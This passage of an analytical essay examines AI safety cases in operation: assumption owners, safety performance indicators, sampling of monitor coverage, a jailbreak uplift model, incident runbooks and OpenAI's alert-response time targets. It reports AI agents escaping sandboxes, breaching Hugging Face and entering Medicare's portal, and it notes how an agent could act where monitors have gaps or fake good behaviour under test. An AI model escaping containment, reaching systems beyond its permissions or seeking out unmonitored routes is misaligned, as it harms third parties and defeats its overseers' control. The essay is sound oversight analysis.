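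Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators follow public leaderboards and developer forums to keep up with elicitation techniques, and offer this as evidence that the original test was thorough. To protect the claim after release, somebody would have to keep checking these sources for as long as the model is available, and rerun the exercises whenever a technique looks promising. Goemans and colleagues also concede that some people keep their improvements to themselves, and that a state may have better training data than any evaluator.

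They propose setting the threshold conservatively. With a limit of 12, the developer in the example could not have claimed inability for a model that scored 14, so the hobbyist's software could not have invalidated that claim. But the developer would have had to hold back the model or build safeguards eight months before anyone could show that they were necessary. A developer under commercial pressure would therefore have reason to prefer a limit of 20.

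### The assumptions side by side

The table's last column gives any indicator, owner or expiry condition attached to the assumption.

| Operating assumption | Where it is stated | What operations would have to do | Indicator, owner or expiry condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in service falls within the assessment | Anthropic's risk reports, as METR describes the pilot | Record which variant serves each customer and check new models against the scope | Expiry: a new model outside the specified scope |
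| Every agentic research job has an approved safety case | OpenAI's Control Room, as Raj reports | Refuse output to jobs without authorisation | Indicator: the job's authorisation, checked by software |
| Models in training cannot reach the live internet | OpenAI's November post | Attack the boundary continually and close the gaps | Expiry, from the September guidelines: a new finding that could void the safety case |
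| Protections suit the access a model has | OpenAI's November post | Review each new tool or connection, as well as each change of stage | Owner: an internal advisory group may review the decision and a board committee may oversee it. Expiry: the next stage |
| Monitors see what models do in deployment | OpenAI's November post | List every deployment and compare the list with what the monitors receive | Indicator: coverage, "all" for internal use with tools and "most" for other settings |
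| Somebody answers priority alerts during training | OpenAI's September guidelines | Staff a rota and test the automatic pause | Indicator: acknowledgement within a set time. Owner: the senior lead for the run |
| Graders have not seen the model's reasoning | OpenAI's September guidelines | Keep training records with the model and check them before release | Owner: the senior lead for the run |
| The developer would notice a novel cyberattack and could withdraw the model in time | Goemans and colleagues | Watch the model's use and the wider threat, and rehearse the withdrawal | Expiry: a change of context starts the revision protocol. No measured indicator or named owner |
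| Outsiders get no more out of the model than evaluators did | Goemans and colleagues | Follow new techniques and repeat the tests | Indicator: the score against a threshold. No named owner |

Measured indicators are most clearly defined where software can read them directly, such as whether a job was authorised or an alert went unanswered. Fewer assumptions have an owner, and the owners in the table are very senior.

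### Owners, vetoes and expiry

OpenAI's September guidelines give the most detailed account of who is responsible, as described in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report. Once a team has written its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report that includes an independent view of the risk. The team has to reply. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. The senior lead for the run is accountable for the safety case, and the company counts this in performance reviews. OpenAI says it is putting these recommendations into practice internally.

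A vice-president who answers for a whole training run owns the safety case, but each assumption also needs an owner, because the vice-president is unlikely to be monitoring the DNS settings. At a British nuclear plant, by contrast, someone signs for each test.

The guidelines handle expiry better. Under them, a developer should have a plan ready to pause every affected run when somebody discovers something that might void the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability. This is close to what nuclear engineers call a limiting condition. To use the plan, whoever finds the vulnerability has to know which safety cases depend on the faulty component. Control Room could supply half of the information needed, since it links jobs to safety cases. The rest would come from an index from each assumption to the safety cases that rely on it, which a developer can build only if its teams write their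 assumptions down.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises the guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, and he wants a failed attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. He is surely right on the second point, because a blocked escape shows that an assumption about the model's behaviour was wrong, even though the sandbox worked. A company that records only successful escapes would keep relying on that assumption.

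### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic let METR review an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report, which the public can't see, together with other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR checked the report's argument, but didn't inspect whether staff at Anthropic keep the argument's conditions true from day to day.

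The text METR reviewed may also differ from the public version. METR (2026) says that it assessed the report as it stood on 11 February and again on 3 March, and that it expected Anthropic to bring the public text into line with the later version. It promised a new review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion, a condition most reviewers don't set.

Outside checks at OpenAI have only begun. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, will have a team of six there for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are close to operating assumptions,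 and Apollo will publish two reports on them. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx's objection matters particularly for operating assumptions, such as the assumption that somebody reviews each new connection. An engineer who skipped that review is more likely to mention it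 in a chat message than in a formal document. The first round of assessments also concentrates on training and internal use, so the public will learn little from it about the conditions under which customers run the models.

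## Turning an assumption into a measured limit

AI developers don't measure whether most of their assumptions about deployment hold, so those assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. Self-driving cars pose a similar problem because they encounter weather, roadworks and pedestrians that nobody tested them against. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires companies to take measurements that could show their safety case is wrong.

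### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. UL 4600 once described these indicators as performance metrics related to safety, a description companies could stretch to cover almost anything. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed defining an indicator as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case", and the standard has since adopted that wording.

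Under this definition, a measure of how smoothly a car takes corners is usually not a safety performance indicator. Passengers care about it, but the safety case may contain no claim that depends on it. A camera's rate of missed objects affects safety, but a rate of 1% means little until engineers work out how many misses the car can tolerate, given its other sensors. In the database example, the number of agent logins that bypass the gateway qualifies, with a limit of zero, but the number of alerts the monitor sends each week does not, because no claim depends on it.

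*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the UL 4600 standard treats two kinds of safety indicator. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators should warn of harm before it happens, for instance by counting how often a car's fail-safes activate unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends that companies compare what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that followed, and recalibrate them. A carmaker with a large fleet can do this because minor collisions happen often enough to count. An AI developer worried about a rare catastrophe has no such record, so it has to trust, partly without evidence, that its leading indicators predict anything.

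The standard also requires a record of the configuration that produced each reading. When a company updates its software, it has to consider whether the indicators need updating too. Otherwise engineers could use last month's readings to support a claim about this month's software.

Ratiu and colleagues treat a breach as a hidden defect in the safety case, even if nobody was hurt. They want the operations, safety and product teams to know in advance who will analyse the breach and find its cause. Those teams may then rewrite the argument, restrict how the vehicles operate, or change the software.

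A breach shows that the claim is false, but Ratiu and colleagues stress that the claim can also be false without one. They also point out that a safety case is usually too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim. Their paper analyses the reasoning behind indicators and contains no fleet data, so it does not show how often a good set of indicators would miss a failure.

### Connecting the readings to the argument

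In a dynamic safety case, the argument changes in response to measurements taken during operation. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in a 2015 paper. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) added measurements to AdvoCATE, their software tool for writing safety cases. They want to catch what they call practical drift, in which staff relax a safeguard to work faster, see no harm, and relax another. The system seems safe throughout while its safety margin shrinks.

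A company could have dozens of indicators but none for the claim that matters. Denney and Pai outline a consistency test for this, based on two procedures. One extracts the indicators from an argument. The other builds a bare argument from a set of indicators, along the lines of "if these safeguards work this often and these causes arise this rarely, the risk is acceptable". If someone builds a bare argument and then extracts its indicators, they must get back exactly the set they started with. If they extract the indicators from the company's full argument and build a bare argument from those, the result may leave out some of the full argument's reasoning but must not add any.

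Denney and Pai intend the test to ensure that every indicator is justified in the argument and every quantity in the argument has an indicator. The database company would fail the test because it measured only one of the three shares multiplied together in its argument.

The preliminary version of AdvoCATE imports data, calculates the indicators and lists each one in green or red beside the claim or assumption it belongs to. Denney and Pai do not list the consistency test among its functions. Even a working consistency test would compare the indicators only with the written argument, so it could not find an assumption that nobody wrote down.

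*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) specifies what should happen to a claim after a breach. An engineer attaches a runtime assumption monitor to the claim. The monitor consists of a condition that software checks during operation and an identity number that links the claim to the logs. If the condition fails, the claim gets the label "Reopened", along with the log or a note of how the system responded. A separate confidence monitor reopens a claim when a confidence score falls below a set value, such as 0.95.

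When the system changes or alerts persist, an impact analysis sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim carries an estimate, made during design, of how much effort new evidence would take. Software can automatically rerun proofs that take little effort, while people do the modelling and review for claims that take a lot of effort to support or where the stakes are high. The claim closes again, under a new version number, once the new evidence is ready. The label "reopened" is useful because it lets a company admit that it no longer knows whether a claim is true without first having to prove it false.

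For their demonstration, Abeywickrama and colleagues designed a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slowing down at one radiation level and halting at a higher one. They modelled the controller that enforces these rules, and a model checker analysed 209 states and confirmed that the controller could never get stuck. They also built a software plugin that reruns probability checks and rewrites the argument whenever an engineer saves a change to the requirements. But the monitors that would reopen a claim during a patrol are still future work, and the engineers typed the labels for them into the argument by hand.

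### How far a reading should change confidence

Denney and Pai calculate how a reading affects risk in an invented example about an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. One safeguard switches off the camera system if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. The operators then let the aircraft stray further before the switch-off, to free the runway sooner. Over the next 10 taxi operations, the safeguard failed four times by the original standard. Adding these results to the tests lowers the success rate to 30 in 42, or 71%.

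The estimated risk of an aircraft leaving the side of the runway rises from about 16 in a million to 24 in a million, a ratio of 1.49. Both estimates are in the "low" category, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. When the operators also relax the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 240 in a million and exceeds the approved level, which can happen even if no aircraft has left the runway.

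Denney and Pai insist that the company keep measuring against the original requirement after it relaxes the safeguard. This is probably the most useful rule in their paper, because if the operators had redefined a failure to match the looser setting, the four failures might not have been recorded.

The example also shows how little 10 observations can prove. Denney and Pai set the limit at two failures in 10 operations. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of samples and fail four or more times in 22%. The calculation also counts six of the 10 operations as successes, although a later step assumes that the runway markings were obscured only four times. If the switch-off wasn't needed in those six operations, the safeguard failed every time it was needed. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted every harmless session as a success for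 its monitor.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, argue that ordinary statistical updating reacts too slowly when performance drops. Their example is a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a success rate of about 95.7%. If it then performs badly in five of the next 10 video frames, adding five successes and five failures to the test record lowers the estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the old results far outnumber the new ones.

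Herd and Heinemann split confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. For each window of 10 frames, their software counts *r* frames within the limit and *s* violations, and calculates

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A clean window gives a belief of 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. With five violations, belief and disbelief are both 0.42. The software merges this result with the existing opinion about the claim, and the added evidence reduces uncertainty. If there were violations, it then moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty. Confidence therefore drops at once after a violation but rises slowly over a clean record.

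Herd and Heinemann tried this in a driving simulator with motorway roadworks. In one scene the detector got several cones wrong, probably because some hid others from view. Confidence in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly, ending lower than it began but with less uncertainty. Confidence rose during a run without violations, and a short run at night left much of the uncertainty in place. These results show that the rule behaves as designed, but the trial did not test whether it would have prevented an accident.

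The threshold matters more than the updating rule. In the trial, a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half the cones in range. A detector that missed four in every 10 cones would be far worse than the one tested, but it would never breach the limit, so confidence in it would keep rising. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning on real roads.

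They expect safety managers to use the updates to decide when to add human oversight, and engineers to use them to decide when to retrain the detector. Auditors would probably prefer periodic summaries. To stop staff from reversing decisions every few minutes, a company could act on a drop in confidence only after it has lasted for a set time.

### Checking that a monitor reviews 99% of sessions

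In another invented example, an AI developer's safety case assumes that a monitor reviews at least 99% of agent sessions. Each week, someone draws 300 sessions at random and checks whether the monitor reviewed them. If it had skipped 1% of all sessions, the chance of finding no skipped sessions in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the monitor reviewed all 300, the company can say with 95% confidence that the unreviewed share is below about 1%. When a sample contains no unreviewed sessions, dividing three by the sample size gives this limit approximately.

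A company can fail this test even when its assumption is true. If the real coverage is 99.5%, a sample of 300 will contain at least one unreviewed session 78% of the time. Even at 99.9%, the company would fail about 13 weekly tests a year. Staff who saw that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them. A sample of 3,000 works better, because the company can then allow up to 20 unreviewed sessions and still support the 99% claim. With real coverage of 99.5%, it would pass about 90% of the time.

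The sample must come from records that the monitor did not create, such as the logs of the servers that run the model. A sample drawn from the monitor's own list will always show full coverage, because the list contains only sessions that the monitor reviewed. In the database example, a check of the gateway's log would have shown full coverage even though a fifth of the commands went through the other login. Billing records are independent of the monitor, but they may omit sessions run by the developer's own staff, who don't pay.

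To see what a fall in coverage does to safety, suppose that review catches 90% of the harmful acts in the sessions it covers. Then

share missed = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *h*)

where *h* is the share of harmful acts that take place in unreviewed sessions. If harmful acts are spread evenly, *h* is the same as the unreviewed share of sessions.

| Sessions reviewed | Harmful acts that fall in unreviewed sessions | Harmful acts missed |
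|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 85% | 15% | 23.5% |
| 85% | 40% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 55% |

At 99.9% coverage, nearly all the misses are acts that the monitor examined but failed to recognise, so a better monitor would help most. At 85%, more than half are acts it never examined, which a better monitor would not catch.

The last row is the most worrying. The company reviews 99.9% of sessions and stays well within its limit, but it misses more than half the harmful acts because half of them happen in the few unreviewed sessions. This could happen if an attacker, or the agent itself, found out which route had no monitor. Coverage supports the safety claim only if we also assume that harm is not concentrated in the unreviewed sessions.

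An average can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on street photographs and found that it spotted about 65% of the people in them overall, but only five out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They estimate a detection rate of 25% for those conditions, which is very uncertain because there were so few examples.

The same could happen to the AI developer if it launched a new tool that accounted for 0.5% of sessions and forgot to connect it to the monitor. Overall coverage would still be 99.5%, within the limit, and a random sample of 300 sessions would have a 22% chance of including none from the tool. To catch this, the developer would need a limit and a separate sample for each route by which people or software reach the model.

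### From a jailbreak to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies continuous measurement to a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore cannot argue that the model is incapable of helping, and has to show that evading the safeguards takes so long that most people would give up.

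Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a red team to get the model to answer them. Each member's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent. The developer tells members when they would have been banned but leaves their accounts open so that the work isn't interrupted. It adds the time it would have taken to get a new account, which a separate team measures. It then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

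The "uplift model" turns this time into an estimate of yearly harm:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates *R* for the assistant with its safeguards and again for a world without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, the extra harm the assistant causes. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant has the wrong subscript, which would turn it into the assistant without safeguards.)

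Safeguards affect the estimate by adding time. If a novice can make *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time the red team measured, and the chance of success stays the same.

Some invented figures illustrate the model. Ten novices a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause $10 million in damage. Each needs answers to 100 requests and can get two a day, and a novice who gets all 100 has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards this takes 50 days, and 40% of the novices would persist that long, so the expected damage is $4 million a year. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 150 days, for a total of 200. Only 5% of the novices would persist that long, so the expected damage falls to $500,000 a year. If the damage would be $200,000 a year without any assistant,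 the assistant's uplift is $300,000, well below the developer's limit of $1 million.

Then somebody posts a jailbreak online, and the red team finds that evasion with it now takes only 10 days. If 35% of the novices would persist for 60 days, the expected damage rises to $3.5 million and the uplift to $3.3 million. The developer learns this by rerunning the calculation, possibly before anyone has carried out an attack.

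Staff can also run the model backwards to set an operating limit. An uplift of $1 million corresponds to 12% of the novices persisting. If 12% would persist for 120 days, evasion must add at least 70 days. Each week, staff can check the red team's results against that 70-day minimum without rerunning the whole model.

Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working throughout deployment. It also searches the internet for jailbreaks and buys them on the dark web. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

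To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. The yearly rate of harm took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. The delay depends on the kind of harm. A month would be far too long if an attacker needed only a few days, a case they leave to future work. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts, though a widely shared jailbreak might well lead to more.

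Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The red team measures the evasion time, but experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's patience. Koopman and Kane require an indicator to come from measurement, so the evasion time would qualify but the dollar figure probably would not. The model is probably more reliable about changes than about totals. If the number of attempts is wrong by a factor of 10, so is every damage estimate, but the jailbreak still multiplies the damage by seven.

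### What indicators miss

Very rare events make poor indicators. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not breach the limit, because it may be the one allowed, and only records from the whole fleet can show whether there are too many. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without an incident. An AI developer that claimed fewer than one catastrophe per billion sessions would need about three billion sessions without one. It might have to restart the count with each new model, because the earlier sessions came from a different system.

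Developers therefore measure something more common that they expect to go wrong first. Such a proxy can stop predicting the harm. The cone detector's indicator was the share of cones it missed, which Herd and Heinemann could count because the simulator recorded where every cone was. Engineers don't have that record for a car on a real road. They might count low-confidence detections instead, but that count would leave out any cone the detector missed with high confidence. Red-team evasion time is also a proxy, for the time a real attacker would need, and it is misleading if attackers know a technique that the team does not.

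Some assumptions can fail without any measurement showing it. The misuse safety case assumes that the model behaves in deployment as it does in evaluation. Clymer and colleagues support this with arguments, for example that current models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. These arguments may be good, but they are not measurements that staff could repeat each week. A developer can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but the count would stay at zero if the model suspected a test and never wrote that down. The developer should therefore record the assumption as unmeasured and set a date or capability level at which people must review it.

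Some failures will remain for which nobody thought to define an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", indicators that measure how well the other indicators work. One records a loss that occurred without any breach lower down in the safety case. Another records a breach of a high-level claim when the indicators on the claims beneath it stayed within their limits. For the database company, this could be a week in which records disappeared although the gateway, the monitor and the response times all looked normal. The company could then see that its list of indicators was incomplete, even if it had not anticipated the cause.

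Other meta-SPIs concern the people who deal with breaches. One records when the same indicator is breached again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach, a sign that they cannot keep up. Another records breaches whose cause nobody could find. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set as incomplete and have not yet tested it.

A meta-SPI that reveals a gap only after a loss is too late if the loss is a catastrophe. A developer could instead use near misses, such as a destructive command that the monitor failed to flag but somebody cancelled by chance.

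## From an alert to a decision to stop

When an indicator crosses its threshold, somebody has to decide whether to stop the system. If the company hasn't settled beforehand who decides, how quickly and on what evidence, the person on duty has to work it out while the system keeps running.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how an AI developer could prepare for this. Its incident response framework has four stages and is based on the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents.

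During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, decides who may act, and agrees with customers what they will use if the model is unavailable. In the second stage, monitoring and analysis, staff gather readings and sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives". A benign positive is unusual activity that the monitor correctly detected but a colleague had approved, such as a planned break-in test. Execution begins once staff confirm an incident. They contain it, fix its cause, alert government agencies and move critical customers to a backup. In recovery and follow-up, the developer decides whether to restore the service and asks why its earlier analysis missed the problem.

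Containing an incident can take much less time than fixing its cause. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, staff can close the account in seconds, but changing the model to refuse such requests takes experiments and testing. Only the containment has to happen before the harm does, so staff shouldn't wait for a full diagnosis to act.

A developer can contain a model without switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues list milder restrictions: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing a feature such as web browsing, or forbidding high-risk uses. Staff can impose a minor, reversible restriction based on a suspicion too weak to justify a shutdown.

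The framework works only where the developer controls access, so it doesn't cover models that people can download. O'Brien and colleagues also do not settle how a company should divide the authority to stop. A year later, Neilon's *From Crisis to Control* (2024) criticized the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for still lacking detailed plans for incidents after release. OpenAI has published more since then, mostly about training and internal use.

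### What a runbook has to settle

O'Brien and colleagues ask for a written plan that names the response team and the decisions each member can make. A runbook specifies the same things for a single alert. The invented runbook below protects the assumption that the agent in the database example reaches the customer database only through the gateway.

| Entry | Invented specimen: agent login outside the gateway |
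|---|---|
| Trigger | The five-minute comparison finds an agent login in the database's record that is missing from the gateway's, or the comparison fails to run twice in a row |
| Owner | The head of the database team |
| Authority to stop | The script acts without asking. The engineer on call may also stop the agent on suspicion alone. Only the owner can lift a stop |
| Time allowed | One minute for the script to reach the safe state, five for the engineer to answer, ten more for her to confirm that the agent can no longer change records |
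| Safe state | The agent has read-only access, through the gateway. Staff make urgent changes by hand |
| Evidence to keep | Copy both login records, the agent's commands and its written reasoning. Do not restart the agent's server first |
| People to notify | Telephone the owner at once, and her deputy after five minutes without an answer. Tell any customer whose records changed within 24 hours, even if the cause is unknown |
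| Condition for restarting | The owner has closed the second route, staff have checked the changed records against the backup, and a colleague from another team has signed for both |

The trigger covers a missing comparison because a broken monitor raises no alerts, and staff could mistake the silence for good news.

The engineer's authority matters most when senior people are unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can use to pause it. They also describe a hypothetical scenario in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most customers but spares a list of essential ones. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without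 them. Until the shutdown, about 15% of the essential customers' requests still return answers to other users' questions. Such exemptions protect customers who can't do without the service, but they also let the incident continue for those customers.

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restarting a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, preferably with outside testers. OpenAI had to set restart conditions in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. This is slow, but nobody has to declare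 the whole system safe at once. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety research given priority.

### The time budget

A response protects an assumption only if it finishes before the harm does:

delay before detection + triage + decision + shutdown < time to harm

Triage is the work of finding out whether an alert is real. Detection delay begins when the system does something wrong, which may be long before anyone receives an alert, so a team can answer every alert in two minutes and still be responding hours after the problem began.

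Suppose the agent in the database example starts deleting 100 records a minute through the unwatched login, and the company can rebuild up to 2,000 records from old emails. The first deletion takes effect within seconds, too quickly for a person to prevent. But the company can still prevent a loss too large to repair if it stops the agent within 20 minutes.

Suppose also that the engineer needs the owner's permission to stop the agent. The comparison runs every five minutes, so detection takes up to five. The engineer then spends 10 minutes checking the alert and 30 waiting for the owner to ring back, and the shutdown takes one. At worst, the total is 46 minutes, and the agent deletes 4,600 records. If the script stops the agent by itself, the total is at worst six minutes and 600 records. A company that requires the owner's permission would save at most five minutes by buying a faster monitor,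 but 30 by letting the engineer decide.

A time budget based on averages can look safer than it is. If each of the four stages meets its time limit 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four meet their limits only about 81% of the time. The response can still meet the overall deadline if a quick stage makes up for a slow one, but a company that plans for typical times will miss it in the worst incidents, when several things go wrong together.

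When people can't react fast enough, the company can automate the stop. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this for irreversible harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They also want people to be able to stop a system when no trigger has fired, because the triggers cover only the failures somebody anticipated.

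The company can also lengthen the time to harm, as the gateway's 15-minute hold does. However, a held command runs unless someone cancels it, so an engineer who sleeps through the alert has in effect approved the command. The company could instead hold flagged commands until someone releases them. Safety would then no longer depend on how fast the engineer wakes up, although customers would wait longer for legitimate changes.

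### OpenAI's half-hour rules

OpenAI published a default of this kind in August 2026, under which teams should pause if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. It applies when the system pages the safety, security and research teams about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams must "conclusively determine" that the alert is false, so they should pause if they are still unsure when the 30 minutes are up.

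OpenAI has a separate target for the time before the page, which is to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces the concerning activity. The two targets add up to an hour, counted from when the activity surfaces, so neither applies if no detector reacts. If an agent misbehaves for a day before any detector reacts, that day counts against the time budget, but staff could still meet both targets.

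OpenAI gave more detail in a post on 29 October, which NDTV Profit describes. Lightweight classifiers screen most activity first. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they clear, in case they missed something. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex skip this screening and go directly to a reviewing model. That model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

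The table adds that interval to the August figures to give the longest delay that OpenAI's own targets would allow for these runs.

| Stage | Allowance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Activity begins until the next check | 30 minutes | A target OpenAI is still moving towards |
| Concern surfaces until the alert | 30 minutes | An aim |
| Alert until the decision | 30 minutes | An expectation of staff |
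| Decision until the activity stops | No figure | |

The total is 90 minutes plus the shutdown. The October post also gives a time of 15 minutes for high-priority alerts to reach staff after the initial alert, when paging is switched on. The total becomes 75 minutes if this time replaces the second row, or 105 if it is added to the other rows. For some critical alerts, the system can pause the workload automatically, which would remove the third row.

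Whether 90 minutes is short enough depends on how quickly the agent could cause harm. It would be short enough for an agent that needs a day to escape its sandbox, but far too long for one that already holds a stolen password. OpenAI hasn't published a time to harm to compare with its targets, so an outsider can add up the left side of the inequality but can't tell whether the inequality holds.

OpenAI's wording also leaves room for a run to continue after a flag. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time. But OpenAI writes only that teams are "expected to" pause, and a tired or hurried team might not. The automatic pause in OpenAI's September guidelines would help if the team were asleep, but not if it answered and then kept arguing.

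Most of this monitoring happens while the agent keeps working. OpenAI leaves the model's training reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alert, for the same reason that it advises against showing graders the model's reasoning. Investigators also work in parallel with training so that they don't hold up runs. As a result, a reviewer may be reading about an action the agent has already taken. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes, in its account of an earlier OpenAI system for coding agents, that a faster monitor could eventually check an action before the agent takes it.

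For customers, by contrast, OpenAI's monitoring does not routinely pass flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, according to NDTV Profit. Where the software supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. OpenAI describes a similar monitor for models that work on long tasks, which can pause a session and alert the user. Pausing is a sensible safe state, but the person who decides whether to resume may be the one who wants the task finished, and OpenAI's half-hour rule for its own staff does not apply to customers.

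### Rehearsed and real response times

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene before the agents reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

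These figures are OpenAI's own. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. It adds that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the original evaluations. The replay therefore suggests that the detectors would have recognised this behaviour if someone had connected them, but it can't show that OpenAI will connect them next time. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done.

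Staff could have taken 10 hours over a decision that OpenAI now expects in half an hour and still have been in time. They would have failed only if they had done nothing, but the replay did not test what people do after an alert. Earlier events give some reason to worry about that. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

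The model's escape through a misconfigured DNS service in September is better evidence, because monitoring caught it while it was happening. Detection and the start of triage together took no more than 18 minutes, according to OpenAI. Business Today reports that the run was still under way at that point. The accounts of the incident give no time for the decision or the shutdown, so half of the time budget is missing here as well. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen containment, for 11 days according to The Tribune.

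The best public figure for the later stages comes from a different organisation, the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during cyber evaluations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. That hour covers triage, decision and shutdown, but not the time the activity went undetected. No published case gives times for all four stages.

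### Twelve weeks to an email

The Medicare case shows what the same budget looks like when no alert fires. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by an agency called Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November 2026.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information.

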